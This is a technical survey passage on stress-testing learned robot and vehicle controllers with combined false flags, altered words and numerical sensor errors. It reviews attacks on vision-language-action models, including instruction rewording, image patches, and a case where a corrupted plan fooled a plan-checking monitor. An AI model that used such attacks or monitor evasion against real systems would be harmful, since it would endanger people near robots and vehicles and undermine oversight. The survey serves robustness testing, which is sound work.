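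The distance is therefore a reasonable limit for an attacker who must get past a detector of unusual inputs. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if such a detector did not flag the altered sample, and they set the detector to flag the least likely 10 percent of unaltered samples. A broken sensor can produce implausible readings, so a test for accidental faults should not exclude a combination just because it is rare in the training data.

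### Limits that depend on the controller

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, replace the uniform limit ε with a separate limit for each numerical input in each state. They worked with simulated robot controllers and did not change any discrete inputs. In a preliminary experiment, they took a PPO policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one input at a time. With no error added, the policy earned a mean reward of 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle made almost no difference, but the same error in the torso's rotation speed reduced the reward to 415.

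Their method looks for the largest limits that keep the loss of reward below a chosen tolerance β. The loss and β refer to the discounted return, the total reward with later rewards counting less. The method approximates the effect of a shift by a slope gᵢ and a curvature term Mᵢ for each input i, and the curvature term includes a penalty for large changes in behaviour. The limit for input i in state s is then

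rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

The constant κ is the same for all inputs and states and increases with β. An input receives a small limit wherever a small error does a lot of damage.

Chen and colleagues tested the limits in 48 settings, combining three simulated robots, four training methods and four values of β. The largest loss from any of four attacks stayed within β in 77 percent of the settings and within 1.25β in 85 percent. In one of the exceptions, a walking robot lost 128 with β set at 40.

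These limits show which inputs are sensitive and when, but they are unsuitable for judging whether a controller is safe because they depend on the controller. A fragile controller receives narrow limits and may pass a test that covers only a tenth of the real sensor error. Comparing two controllers requires using the same limits for both and basing those limits on the sensors.

### Separate and shared budgets

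The budget (d, ε) limits discrete and numerical changes separately, so an attacker can make all d discrete changes and still use the whole of ε. With a shared budget, each discrete change leaves less for the numerical inputs. Example A in the previous section shows the difference. The controller's margin is 1.0, a false flag reduces it by 0.6, and the largest numerical shift reduces it by 0.45.

| Budget | Discrete loss | Numerical loss | Total loss | Remaining margin |
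|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Shared, flag uses half | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Shared, flag uses all | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The controller fails with separate budgets but stays safe with either shared budget. If the flag uses a share p of the budget, the total loss is 0.6 + 0.45(1 − p), which exceeds 1.0 only when p is below about 0.11. A report that uses a shared budget therefore has to state how much of it a discrete change uses.

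Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied shared budgets for image classifiers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their attacker uses a fraction β of the budget on one kind of change and 1 − β on another. They proved that, for a linear classifier and two kinds of pixel noise with different norms, this attacker does no better than one who picks the more harmful kind for each image. If one kind can lower the classifier's margin by at most 0.6 and the other by at most 0.45, a mixture can lower it by at most 0.6β + 0.45(1 − β). This weighted average never exceeds 0.6, so any failure that a mixture can cause in this setting can also be caused by one kind alone.

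The argument requires both kinds of change to be divisible, but a flag cannot be partly false. If falsifying the flag uses half the budget, it still has its full effect of 0.6 and leaves enough budget for half the noise, so joint failures occur for margins between 0.6 and 0.825. They disappear if the flag uses the whole budget. They can also disappear if the remaining half is enough to falsify another flag, because two false flags with an effect of 0.6 each would do more damage than one false flag with some noise.

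Tramèr and Boneh found a similar exception for images. In their mathematical model, a small rotation or translation moves the most informative feature to one of N positions, so it resembles a discrete change. For a linear classifier in this model whose largest weight is on that feature, mixing such a movement with pixel noise is strictly more harmful than choosing one of them. Mixing also did more harm in experiments with neural networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.8 percent against an attacker who chose one kind of change and 62.6 percent against one who mixed them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent.

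Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, objected that the shared budget restricts the attacker unreasonably. People cannot tell a slightly rotated photograph from the same rotated photograph with faint noise added, so there is no reason to reduce the noise after a rotation. They gave each kind of change its full budget. One CIFAR-10 classifier, which they had trained against each kind separately, was correct on 49.9 percent of images when the attacker could use only one kind and on 14.3 percent when the attacker could use both. At least 35.6 percent of the test images therefore withstood the attacks that used one kind of change but not those that combined both. Both kinds of change were numerical, and the experiment tested a classifier rather than a controller.

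Separate budgets are the natural choice for faults in separate sensors, because an error in a flag does not reduce the possible error in a distance reading. A shared budget makes sense for an attacker with a limited resource, such as an intruder who can alter only three messages before the system notices, because changes to flags and numbers count toward the same limit.

### One gradient search for each discrete option

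When there are few discrete options, the most reliable method is to try all of them:

1. List every permitted discrete observation with at most d changes.
2. For each one, choose random numerical values within ε of the true ones.
3. Calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to the numerical inputs and take a small step in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. If an input has moved beyond its limit, return it to the limit.
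5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from other random values.
6. Run the real controller on the observation with the lowest margin and check the action against the safety rule.

Steps 2 to 5 are called projected gradient descent (PGD). The random starts matter because the gradient can be zero at the true observation. In the ReLU example of the previous section, the margin under the false flag is flat until the numerical input exceeds 0.1, and the permitted range runs from −0.3 to 0.3. A search from the true value of 0 never moves, but a random start has a one in three chance of landing where the margin slopes downwards. With 20 random starts, the chance of missing the slope is about 0.03 percent. When there are many numerical inputs, the useful region can be a much smaller part of the permitted range.

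With the vertical time fixed, the ACAS Xu array has four false advisories to test. Running 20 starts of 50 steps for each advisory takes 4,000 gradient calculations per state, which is little computation for such small networks.

Longer lists quickly take too long to search. Suppose each word of a ten-word instruction has 20 permitted replacements. There are 200 instructions with one change, 18,200 with one or two, and 978,200 with one to three. If the controller takes 0.1 seconds per calculation, evaluating all 18,200 instructions once takes about half an hour. Running a 100-step search on the image for each of them takes about two days for a single state, even if computing a gradient takes no longer than an ordinary evaluation.

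A method that takes less computation is to find the most harmful discrete change first and then search over the numerical changes. As the previous section showed, this can miss a flag that does little damage alone but makes the controller more sensitive to numerical changes. Rowe and colleagues attacked images with a version of this method, trying 300 combinations of rotation and translation and adding pixel noise only to the worst one. Their figure of 14.3 percent may therefore be too high, since another combination could have been more vulnerable to the noise. A compromise is to keep the ten or twenty most harmful discrete options, add a random sample of the others and run a numerical search on each.

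### Searching over probabilities

M-Attack avoids the long list by replacing each category with a set of probabilities. A flag might be 70 percent "weak left" and 30 percent "weak right" during the search, although the controller never receives such a value in operation. These probabilities can change gradually, so one gradient search can adjust the flags and the numbers together:

1. Start with the true numerical values and give each true category a probability of nearly 1.
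2. Change the numbers in the direction that increases the classifier's expected error.
3. Change the probabilities in the same way, with a penalty for moving too far from the true categories.
4. Bring the numbers and probabilities back within their permitted ranges, and repeat.
5. At the end, draw several sets of categories from the probabilities and keep the most harmful one.

To adapt the method to a controller, the tester replaces the classifier's error with the negative of the margin. The penalty only approximates the limit on the number of changes, so some of the final samples may exceed d. The tester has to discard these and run the controller on the rest, because a failure at "30 percent weak right" cannot occur.

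Xu and colleagues compared M-Attack with two methods that alter the numbers first and then the categories, either by trying every combination of the most influential categories or by changing them one at a time. The classifiers were small neural networks for detecting fraudulent payments and predicting loan defaults and advertisement clicks. M-Attack succeeded more often on the payment and advertising data, while all three did well on the loan data. Changing the categories first made little difference to the two-stage methods.

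Part of this advantage may come from having to avoid detection, because M-Attack could adjust both kinds of input to keep the combination plausible. But at equal mixed Mahalanobis distance, M-Attack still produced a larger error than the other methods. The comparison does not show how many successful attacks needed both kinds of change, so it cannot be used to estimate how common joint failures are.

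M-Attack takes a fixed number of steps regardless of how many categories may change, which makes it practical for inputs with dozens of categories. The method that changed categories one at a time was even faster. For four false advisories, using the probabilities has no advantage over using the full list, and it also requires access to the controller's gradients.

Mathov and colleagues use another continuous representation. They train a function that maps the mixed data into a continuous space, where similar samples lie close together, and then a substitute model that classifies samples from that space. The attacker runs the gradient search on the substitute and tries the resulting samples on the real model. This works even if the real model has no usable gradients, as with decision trees. The substitute may fail where the real model does not, and a search on it may miss the real model's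 failures, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the real model is robust.

### Alternating samples and gradient steps

A gradient describes how the margin changes only near one point. If the margin jumps, as it can when a flag selects a different network, a gradient search may never reach the region beyond the jump. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling & Descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, 2023) alternates wide sampling with gradient steps. The sampling uses an evolutionary method, which concentrates new samples around the ones that worked best. The paper applies the combined method to image models, changing the parameters of three-dimensional scenes or the contents of small image patches.

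For a controller, the tester would sample combinations of flags and numbers, use gradient steps to improve the numbers in the best few, and choose the next samples based on the results. This method makes sense when there are too many discrete options to list but each evaluation takes little compute. If the tester can see only the controller's actions, sampling still works without the gradient steps, though it usually needs more evaluations.

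### Solving the problem exactly

Mixed-integer programming can find the lowest margin within the budget instead of just a low one. It minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each category becomes a variable that is 0 or 1, and a constraint limits the number of changes to d. The limits on the numerical inputs are already linear.

A ReLU unit needs one more binary variable, z, which is 1 if the unit is active. Let a be the unit's input, which lies between l and u, and let y be its output, with l below zero and u above it. The constraints are

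y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ uz, y ≤ a − l(1 − z).

When z is 0, they force y to be 0. When z is 1, they force y to equal a.

In the earlier example, the margin is 1 − 6y and a = x + 0.6c − 0.7, where c is 0 or 1 and x lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The unit's input therefore lies between l = −1 and u = 0.2. The only binary variables are c and z, so the solver has to solve at most four ordinary linear problems. It finds the lowest margin, −0.2, at c = 1, z = 1 and x = 0.3, without needing to follow a slope.

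The number of cases can double with every unit that might be active or inactive within the budget. Solvers can rule out many cases without examining them, but large image networks are usually still too large to solve. The method is practical for small networks, narrow numerical limits and few discrete inputs. If the solver finishes and the lowest margin is positive, it has proved that no failure exists within the budget (see the section on certificates).

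### Searching a learned model of the system

The methods so far search for a single bad decision. A failure may also depend on a sequence of decisions and on the system's modes, such as a vehicle's gears. Kötz and Åkesson (2026), in *Learning Neural Hybrid Surrogates for Gradient-Based Falsification*, search for unsafe runs of systems with modes. They learn the modes and the motion within each mode from recorded runs, then estimate the conditions for switching between modes. The learned model is differentiable, so a gradient search can look for a run that breaks the safety rule. They then repeat that run on the original system to rule out failures that exist only in the model.

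The method found violations for most of the safety rules in the benchmarks with fewer simulations than other tools. It is worth the effort when each simulation is slow or expensive and enough recorded runs are available. The modes are part of the system, not false inputs to a controller, so a test for joint failures would have to add false flags and sensor errors to the search.

### Attacks that ignore categories

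A tool that accepts mixed data does not necessarily change both kinds of input. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five common attacks on classifiers with 11 tabular datasets, three of which contained categories as well as numbers. On the neural networks, PGD changed about half of the categorical features, but the other four attacks changed at most about 1 percent of them. Two of those four, FGSM and BIM, changed most of the numerical features.

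Even PGD's changes may not be valid replacements. The benchmark stores each category in its own column, and the percentages appear to count these columns. In the Adult dataset, eight categorical features use 99 columns. Replacing a category changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so replacing all eight would change 16 of the 99. An attack that changes half the columns must therefore leave many features without a valid category. The likely cause is PGD's random start, which shifts every column up or down. Because each column starts at 0 or 1, the limits of 0 and 1 cancel about half of these shifts.

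Suppose, out of 100 states, numerical errors alone cause failures in 20, false flags alone cause failures in another 15, and another 10 fail only when both are present. An attack that changes only numbers gives a robustness score of 80 percent, while the correct score is 55 percent. The 80 percent looks like a result for mixed inputs but applies only to the budget (0, ε). Before relying on such an attack, the tester should count how many of its altered observations contain a valid discrete change.

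Poor settings can also hide failures. He and colleagues found that BIM succeeded less often against one kind of network when they gave it a larger budget. On one dataset with only numerical features, its success rate fell from 100 to about 40 percent. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true failure rate cannot fall. Reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps removed the drop. A tester can check for this problem by increasing ε and confirming that the number of failures never decreases.

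### Showing that each change is harmless alone

One unsafe observation proves that a controller can fail within the joint budget. Showing that the failure requires both discrete and numerical changes also depends on testing each kind of change alone. The single-change search is the main weakness of many possible tests, because a weak search can miss failures that one kind of change causes alone, which makes them look joint.

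The error can be large. Suppose a joint search finds unsafe actions in 100 states, and a single change is enough in 90 of them. If the single-change tests detect 80 percent of these 90, they miss 18. The tester then reports 28 joint failures, although only 10 are real.

Rowe and colleagues, for example, attacked the same classifier with PGD and with a stronger attack called Adaptive AutoAttack. With the stronger attack used throughout, the difference between single and combined changes was 35.6 percentage points. Using PGD for the single changes and the stronger attack for the combination would have raised the difference to 39.4 points. The extra 3.8 points would have come entirely from single-change failures that PGD missed.

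The discrete test is often the easier one to complete. With the numerical inputs at their true values, each discrete option needs only one evaluation, so an exhaustive test of the ACAS Xu advisory takes four evaluations. Even the 18,200 altered instructions in the earlier example are manageable. Testing every option shows whether any of them causes a failure, whereas a gradient search over category probabilities can miss one.

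The numerical test is harder because there are infinitely many possible shifts. It should get at least as much computation as the joint search. If the joint search uses 4,000 gradient steps on four false advisories, the numerical test should use 4,000 steps on the true advisory, with 80 random starts instead of 20. Both should use the same algorithm, and the tester should tune the step size for each.

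Once the joint search has found an unsafe pair, the tester checks whether either change causes a failure alone by restoring only the true flags, then only the true numbers. If both resulting observations and the true one are safe, the pair is a joint failure in the weaker sense, and no further search is necessary. If the pair contains several false flags, the tester should also restore them one at a time, because some may have no effect.

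For the stronger sense, the numerical shift from the failing pair is a good starting point for another search under the true flags, because it has already lowered the margin under the false flags and may be close to a failure under the true ones. A search that does not use gradients is also necessary. Tramèr and Boneh found that some of their MNIST networks had learned to ignore small pixel values, which made the gradient zero. These networks looked robust to certain kinds of noise until attacks that used only the classifier's decisions broke them. One network trained against three kinds of noise classified only 52 percent of images correctly under these attacks.

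If the network is small enough, mixed-integer programming can replace the numerical search and prove that no shift within ε causes a failure by itself. Without such a proof, the tester can report only that the numerical search found no failure in, say, 4,000 steps and 80 starts, and should call the joint failure apparent. The reported share of joint failures could then be too high or too low, because a weak single-change test raises it and a weak joint search lowers it (see the section on prevalence).

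## What experiments on robots and vehicles show about combined changes

Five published studies disturb more than one input or stage of a learned controller in a robot or a vehicle. Four questions decide whether a study of this kind has found joint failures:

1. Which of the altered inputs were discrete?
2. Did the researchers also test each kind of change alone?
3. Did the single changes have the same budget as the combined change?
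4. Did the controller do something unsafe, or did it only fail at its task?

Three of the studies test vision-language-action models, which receive both words and pixels. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can also target the robot's numerical readings of its own state, such as joint positions. All three studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, such as putting a carton of orange juice in a basket. The tasks form four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and those in Long take several steps.

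### VLA-Fool: text, images and both

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, after it had been fine-tuned on LIBERO. Their collection of attacks, VLA-Fool, changes the text, the image or both. The text attacks reworded the instruction or added text before or after it. Some rewordings replaced an object's name with a vague word such as "it", and others changed a colour, made a position vague or introduced a negation. The image attacks added noise or placed a patterned patch in the scene or on the robot's arm. The combined attack chose the text and image changes together to disrupt the match between the words and the parts of the image.

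| Input changed | Attack | Average share of tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Blurred position or quantity | 39.9% |
| Text | Meaningless characters after the instruction | 82.3% |
| Image | Gaussian noise | 48.5% |
| Image | Patch in the scene | 75.4% |
| Image | Patch on the robot's arm | 100% |
| Both | Combined attack, four versions | 95.6% to 100% |

The combined attack did more damage than every text attack and every image attack except the patch on the arm. One would expect this if joint failures were common, but the comparison does not establish that they are, because Yan and colleagues do not say how many words the combined attack could replace or how far it could alter the image.

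The results also suggest that the discrete change may have been large. The table for the combined attack lists the four suites as both rows and columns, and omits the cells that pair a suite with itself. The paper does not explain this layout, but the attack may have paired a task from one suite with an instruction or scene from another. If so, it may have replaced the whole instruction, and a robot that carried out the new instruction perfectly would still have failed the original task.

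The patch on the arm made the robot fail every task without any change to the text. If the combined budget allows this patch, these tests can contain no joint failures in the stronger sense, because an image change alone is always enough to cause failure. A test for joint failures needs single changes weak enough that the controller can still succeed.

Even with equal budgets, researchers could not tell from failure rates alone how many runs fail only under the combined change. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, a text change alone causes 50 failures, an image change alone causes 50, and the two together cause 100. If the two sets of 50 runs do not overlap, a single change explains every failure. If they are the same 50 runs, the other 50 fail only under the combination. The failure rates are the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to start the robot from the same state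 under each condition and compare the outcomes state by state. Yan and colleagues report only the rates.

The sample also seems small. Most of the single-change failure rates for the long tasks are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each rate comes from about 24 runs. If so, a rate of 75 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 55 to 88 percent, and many of the differences between attacks could be due to chance.

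VLA-Fool counts failed tasks, whether or not the robot did anything unsafe. In one published example, after the instruction was reworded, the robot moved to the correct area but closed its gripper on air. This counts as a failure, although it breaks no obvious safety rule.

### Failed tasks and unsafe actions in RedVLA

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe behaviour directly. They placed a risky object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, near the path of the robot's gripper in LIBERO scenes and adjusted its position over up to ten rounds. A program checked each run for a specific violation, such as gripping the knife, knocking over the bottle or pressing on something with more than 100 newtons of force. The six models' average violation rates ranged from 64.9 to 95.5 percent. The instruction stayed the same and the object was actually in the scene, so this main experiment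 changed the true state of the world rather than the controller's observation of it.

In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues disturbed the inputs one at a time, with and without the risky object, so they never disturbed the text and the image together. The four text disturbances were a garbled instruction, an empty one, one with the opposite meaning and an unrelated one. The four image disturbances were two kinds of blur, black rectangles and heavy compression. The results appear to come from π0, one of the six models, because the figures for undisturbed inputs match those for π0. The table gives some of these results as percentages of runs.

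| Disturbance | Task completed, no risky object | Unsafe, no risky object | Unsafe, with risky object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 0.5 | 93.2 |
| Empty instruction | 47.1 | 5.2 | 81.9 |
| Opposite instruction | 46.7 | 5.1 | 95.8 |
| Black rectangles in the image | 31.1 | 3.8 | 63.7 |
| Heavy compression of the image | 74.4 | 0.6 | 95.2 |

These figures show that task failure is a poor predictor of unsafe actions. The black rectangles lowered the success rate by 63 percentage points but raised the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 3.3 points. The true increase may be somewhat larger, since the program checked only for the violation chosen for each scene, and some violations may be impossible without the risky object. Still, the rate of unsafe actions in VLA-Fool could be much lower than its failure rates of 95 percent or more.

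In the main experiment, between 36 percent of all runs (for OpenVLA) and 64 percent (for a model called π0.5) completed the task but committed the violation. VLA-Fool's measure would also be wrong about these runs, because it would record them all as successes.

With the risky object present, most input disturbances made unsafe behaviour less common. The black rectangles reduced it from 93.2 to 63.7 percent, perhaps because a robot that can barely see acts less overall and so reaches for the knife less often. The opposite instruction and the compression raised it slightly, but neither could have raised it much because the object alone already caused a violation in 93.2 percent of runs. These tests combine a false observation with a changed world, so their failures are not joint failures as defined here.

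With an empty instruction, the robot still completed nearly half of the tasks, so it must often have worked out what to do from the images. Where the images are enough, a false word may have little effect, alone or combined with other changes. A test for joint failures should use scenes where the words determine the correct action, such as a table with two bowls and an instruction that names one.

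The undisturbed runs in RedVLA also help interpret VLA-Fool, which reports no undisturbed baseline. In RedVLA, the version of OpenVLA for long tasks completed only 53.7 percent of them without disturbance. In VLA-Fool, the robot completed about 67 percent of the long tasks under one kind of image noise. The higher rate is probably due to differences in how the two studies set up their runs, rather than to the noise. Still, some of the failures that VLA-Fool attributes to attacks would probably have occurred without them.

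### Disturbing the stages of a model one at a time

Some newer models reason before they act, which adds a stage where errors can enter. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared three models on LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT turns observations directly into movements. DeepThinkVLA first writes a short plan in words. RD-VLA refines an internal set of numbers twelve times before it chooses a movement. The researchers disturbed the image, the written plan or the final movement, but only one per run, and did not change the instruction.

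The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with each figure based on 600 runs. Projected gradient descent produced the optimised change, which could alter each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Image disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA | RD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| Optimised change | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |

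RD-VLA was by far the most fragile of the three models. Trinh and colleagues suspected that each round of refinement magnified the error, so they varied the number of rounds. An error in the image changed the movement by almost exactly the same amount after 8 rounds as after 12, which rules out that explanation. The study tested only one model of each reasoning type, so it cannot show that all models of RD-VLA's type are this fragile. Random errors in the final movement affected all three models alike. Success stayed at 76 percent or more with small errors and fell to 9 percent or less when the errors were five times as large.

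Trinh and colleagues made the discrete change in DeepThinkVLA's plan, which is its written reasoning. They replaced the name of the target object with that of another object, which lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points in one set of runs. The controller writes the plan itself but then acts on it, so the plan counts as a discrete input, like the stored choices discussed earlier.

However, when the researchers altered only the image, the wording of the plan also changed, and larger changes in wording tended to go with larger changes in the movement (a correlation of 0.44). A purely numerical attack can therefore cause a discrete change inside the model. To measure the effect of the image alone, a tester has to keep the original plan fixed while altering the image, and compare the results with runs in which the plan can change.

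A monitor that compared the plan with the instruction detected the swapped names almost perfectly. When the attacker also put the correct name back somewhere in the corrupted plan, the monitor did no better than chance, and the attack did just as much damage to the task. An attacker who can alter the plan can therefore combine two edits, one to mislead the robot and another to hide the first. The monitor also missed most of the image attacks.

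Trinh and colleagues tested random image noise and the swapped name separately, but not together. The noise lowered DeepThinkVLA's task success by 0.3 percentage points, and the swapped name lowered it by about 8. If the two disturbances affected separate runs and did not interact, applying both would lower success by at most about 8.3 points. A much larger drop would be evidence that they make each other worse. Testing the combination would be useful and would require no new attack. The study measured only task success, so it does not show how either disturbance affects safety.

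### Delayed inputs in a driving simulator

Sensors can also deliver correct readings too late. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, tested such delays on driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The policies receive a camera image and a list of numbers containing the car's speed and planned route. At each step, a second learned policy, the split temporal adversary, decides whether to replace one of these two inputs with its value from ten steps earlier, and which one. It can do this in at most 30 of the 50 steps in a run.

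The adversary's choice to delay an input or not is discrete, but the values that reach the driving policy are all numerical. The outcome, however, is a collision, which is plainly unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, out of 250 runs for each figure. SAC, like PPO, is a standard training algorithm, and DARRL is a method designed to resist altered observations.

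| Disturbance | PPO | SAC | DARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| One input delayed, random times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Both inputs delayed, random times | 12.0 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| One input delayed, learned times | 35.6 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| Optimised changes to the values, learned times | 16.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 |

The second and third rows compare a single change with a combined one, but at unequal budgets. Both adversaries could act in the same number of steps, but the one in the third row delayed two inputs each time instead of one. The difference in collisions is clear only for PPO. For the other two policies it is three and six collisions in 250 runs, which could be chance. PPO's drop below its undisturbed collision rate in the second row could also be chance.

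The comparison also raises doubt about Xiong and Chang's explanation, which attributes the danger to the mismatch between an old image and current numbers. When the adversary delays both inputs by ten steps, they match each other again, and the policy receives a complete observation of the past. At random times, this did at least as much harm as the mismatch, so old information may be dangerous even when the inputs match. The large effect of the learned adversary does not settle the question, because that adversary used both a mismatch and better timing.

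The single-change tests that would settle this question are missing for these three policies. They would use one adversary that can delay only the image and another that can delay only the numbers, with the same learned timing and the same 30 steps. The published adversary could delay the image at one step and the numbers at the next, so a run could contain both kinds of change without any single observation containing both. A definition based on one decision does not cover a failure that builds up this way, so the next section extends the definition to whole runs.

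Xiong and Chang also attacked a driving policy that uses a vision-language model. The policy takes a written instruction, which is a discrete input, but the adversary delayed only the images. At this budget, image delays alone raised the collision rate from 2 to 62 percent.

### A walking robot that falls only under combinations

An older experiment provides the best comparison of single and combined changes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms. A team had used the controller in a robotics contest held in tunnels and caves, and it rarely failed in the field. The result is not direct evidence about more recent walking controllers, but the experiment's design is still a good example to follow.

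The researchers trained adversaries that could use up to three disturbances:

- a false velocity command, up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction and 0.5 radians per second for turning;
- an error of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
- a force of up to 15 newtons on the feet.

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, which excluded sudden jumps. The researchers trained a separate adversary for each of the seven combinations of disturbances and recorded whether it could make the simulated robot fall.

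| Disturbances available | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Command | no |
| Orientation | no |
| Force | no |
| Command and orientation | yes |
| Command and force | yes |
| Orientation and force | yes |
| All three | yes |

Every pair of disturbances succeeded, although each disturbance failed on its own. Each disturbance had the same limit alone as in a pair, so the comparison uses equal, separate budgets. In the linear model, this corresponds to each disturbance having an effect smaller than the margin and any two together having a larger one. The model is only an analogy here, since a fall results from many decisions.

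All three disturbances are numerical, so none of these falls is a joint failure as defined here. The combination of command and orientation is the most relevant because it consists only of altered inputs, whereas the force is a physical push on the robot. Shi and colleagues also tested this combination on the real robot. As in the simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2 degrees. Errors of this size are realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees when it walked on a flat indoor floor.

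The single-change tests are the weakest part of this evidence. Each "no" in the table means that one type of learned search found no fall, and results in the same study depended on how the search was set up. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary simply to minimise the walking controller's reward, it failed to make the robot fall. An adversary rewarded for making the robot fall, tilt and overload its joints succeeded. A better search might likewise find a way to cause a fall by changing only the command. The table also gives only success or failure, without the number of attempts or the share of runs that ended in a fall. Under the previous section's rule on single-change tests, these falls are evidence of an apparent interaction.

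Simpler searches would have missed the problem. On a more basic controller, four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limit succeeded every time. The researchers also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to use a joystick to topple a simulated robot running the basic controller. Each volunteer had five minutes and could combine pushes of up to 100 newtons with false commands. Three succeeded, so access to both kinds of disturbance is evidently of little use without a good way to choose them.

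### The studies against the four questions

None of the five studies demonstrates a joint failure as defined here.

| Study | Discrete change | Each kind tested alone? | Same budget? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (VLA-Fool) | Words of the instruction | Yes | Not stated | Failed task |
| Zhang and colleagues (RedVLA) | Words of the instruction | Yes, but text and image never together | No combined test | Unsafe behaviour |
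| Trinh and colleagues | Object name in one model's written plan | Yes, but never together | No combined test | Failed task |
| Xiong and Chang | None | No separate tests of image and numbers, except images alone on one policy | No | Collision |
| Shi and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | Fall |

None of these experiments could have counted joint failures, so they do not show that such failures are rare in robots and vehicles. VLA-Fool combined discrete and numerical inputs but did not match the budgets or measure safety. The study of the walking robot matched the budgets and measured falls, but had no discrete input.

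The missing experiment would need only existing parts. A tester could take LIBERO's 40 tasks, choose five starting states for each, and run the robot from every state under four conditions: true inputs, a changed word, a slightly altered image, and both changes. A program like RedVLA's would check each of the 800 runs for unsafe behaviour. If only the run with both changes was unsafe, that state would contain a joint failure in the weaker sense. Showing a joint failure in the stronger sense would also require the single-change searches described in the previous section.

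Chance could distort the count of joint failures, because many of these models draw random numbers to produce their movements and two runs from the same state can end differently. If the disturbances had no effect and every run had an independent 5 percent chance of being unsafe, the probability that only the fourth run was unsafe would be 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3 percent. About nine of the 200 starting states would then appear to contain a joint failure. Using the same random numbers in all four runs reduces this error, and repeating the runs with several sets of random numbers shows how much remains.

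## From one wrong action to an unsafe run

A wrong action causes harm only if later actions do not correct it in time. Suppose an aircraft flies at 600 feet per second and the controller orders a needless weak turn for one second. The heading changes by 1.5 degrees. Without a correction, the aircraft will be about 785 feet off its path after another 30,000 feet, which is more than the 500 feet of horizontal separation that defines a near mid-air collision. But the aircraft takes 50 seconds to fly 30,000 feet, and the controller makes a new decision every second. If only 3,000 feet remain, the same mistake moves the aircraft 79 feet off its path, but the controller has only five seconds to correct it.

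Lasting errors are harder to correct because they also distort later decisions. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding of effects along the run as the main difference from attacks on classifiers.

Two recent robot experiments suggest how much the duration of an error matters. In *REAP* (2026), a planner rearranged objects on a table and replanned once if the observed state differed from the expected one. When it misread whether a cell was occupied, 91 to 100 percent of the runs that needed replanning succeeded, because the next reading was correct. When placed objects drifted by 5 or 10 millimetres, only 7 to 19 percent succeeded. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a vision-language-action model ran with a constant vertical offset in its movement commands. It succeeded in 22 of 36 runs at the smallest offsets, and in 14,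 then 3, then 0 as the offset grew. Neither experiment tested an attack, and the drift changed the robot's surroundings and the offset its movements, rather than its observations.

### Three tests and their budgets

A tester can alter a single decision, one moment of a run, or the whole run. These tests measure different things, and the budget (d, ε) has a different meaning in each.

| Test | Altered observations | Budget to report | Failure |
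|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | One | (d, ε) | Unsafe action |
| One perturbation | One, or a short stretch, followed by accurate ones | (d, ε), the starting time and the number of steps | Unsafe state later in the run |
| Every step | Any or all | (d, ε) per step, and the totals for the run | Unsafe state during the run |

A controller can pass the one-decision test and still have an unsafe run, as the vehicle that wavered in front of an obstacle showed, and a controller that fails the test may recover. The two tests of whole runs are more closely related. An adversary that may act at every step can cause any failure that one perturbation can, by leaving the other observations alone.

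In a one-perturbation test, the adversary can choose when to apply the perturbation. If a false advisory combined with a distance error causes harm at 3 of the 60 seconds in an encounter, an attacker who picks the moment always succeeds, while a fault at a random second causes harm one time in 20.

If every step can be perturbed, d = 1 allows 60 false advisories in those 60 seconds. Independent faults would practically never produce such a series, but a broken data link or an attacker could. The tester should therefore report the total number of discrete changes and what could cause them. The tester can also limit the number of altered steps, as *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) does for attacks on driving policies. Even if only 3 of the 60 seconds are altered, there are 34,220 ways to choose them and, with four possible false advisories at each, about 2.2 million sequences to try before adding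 any numerical error.

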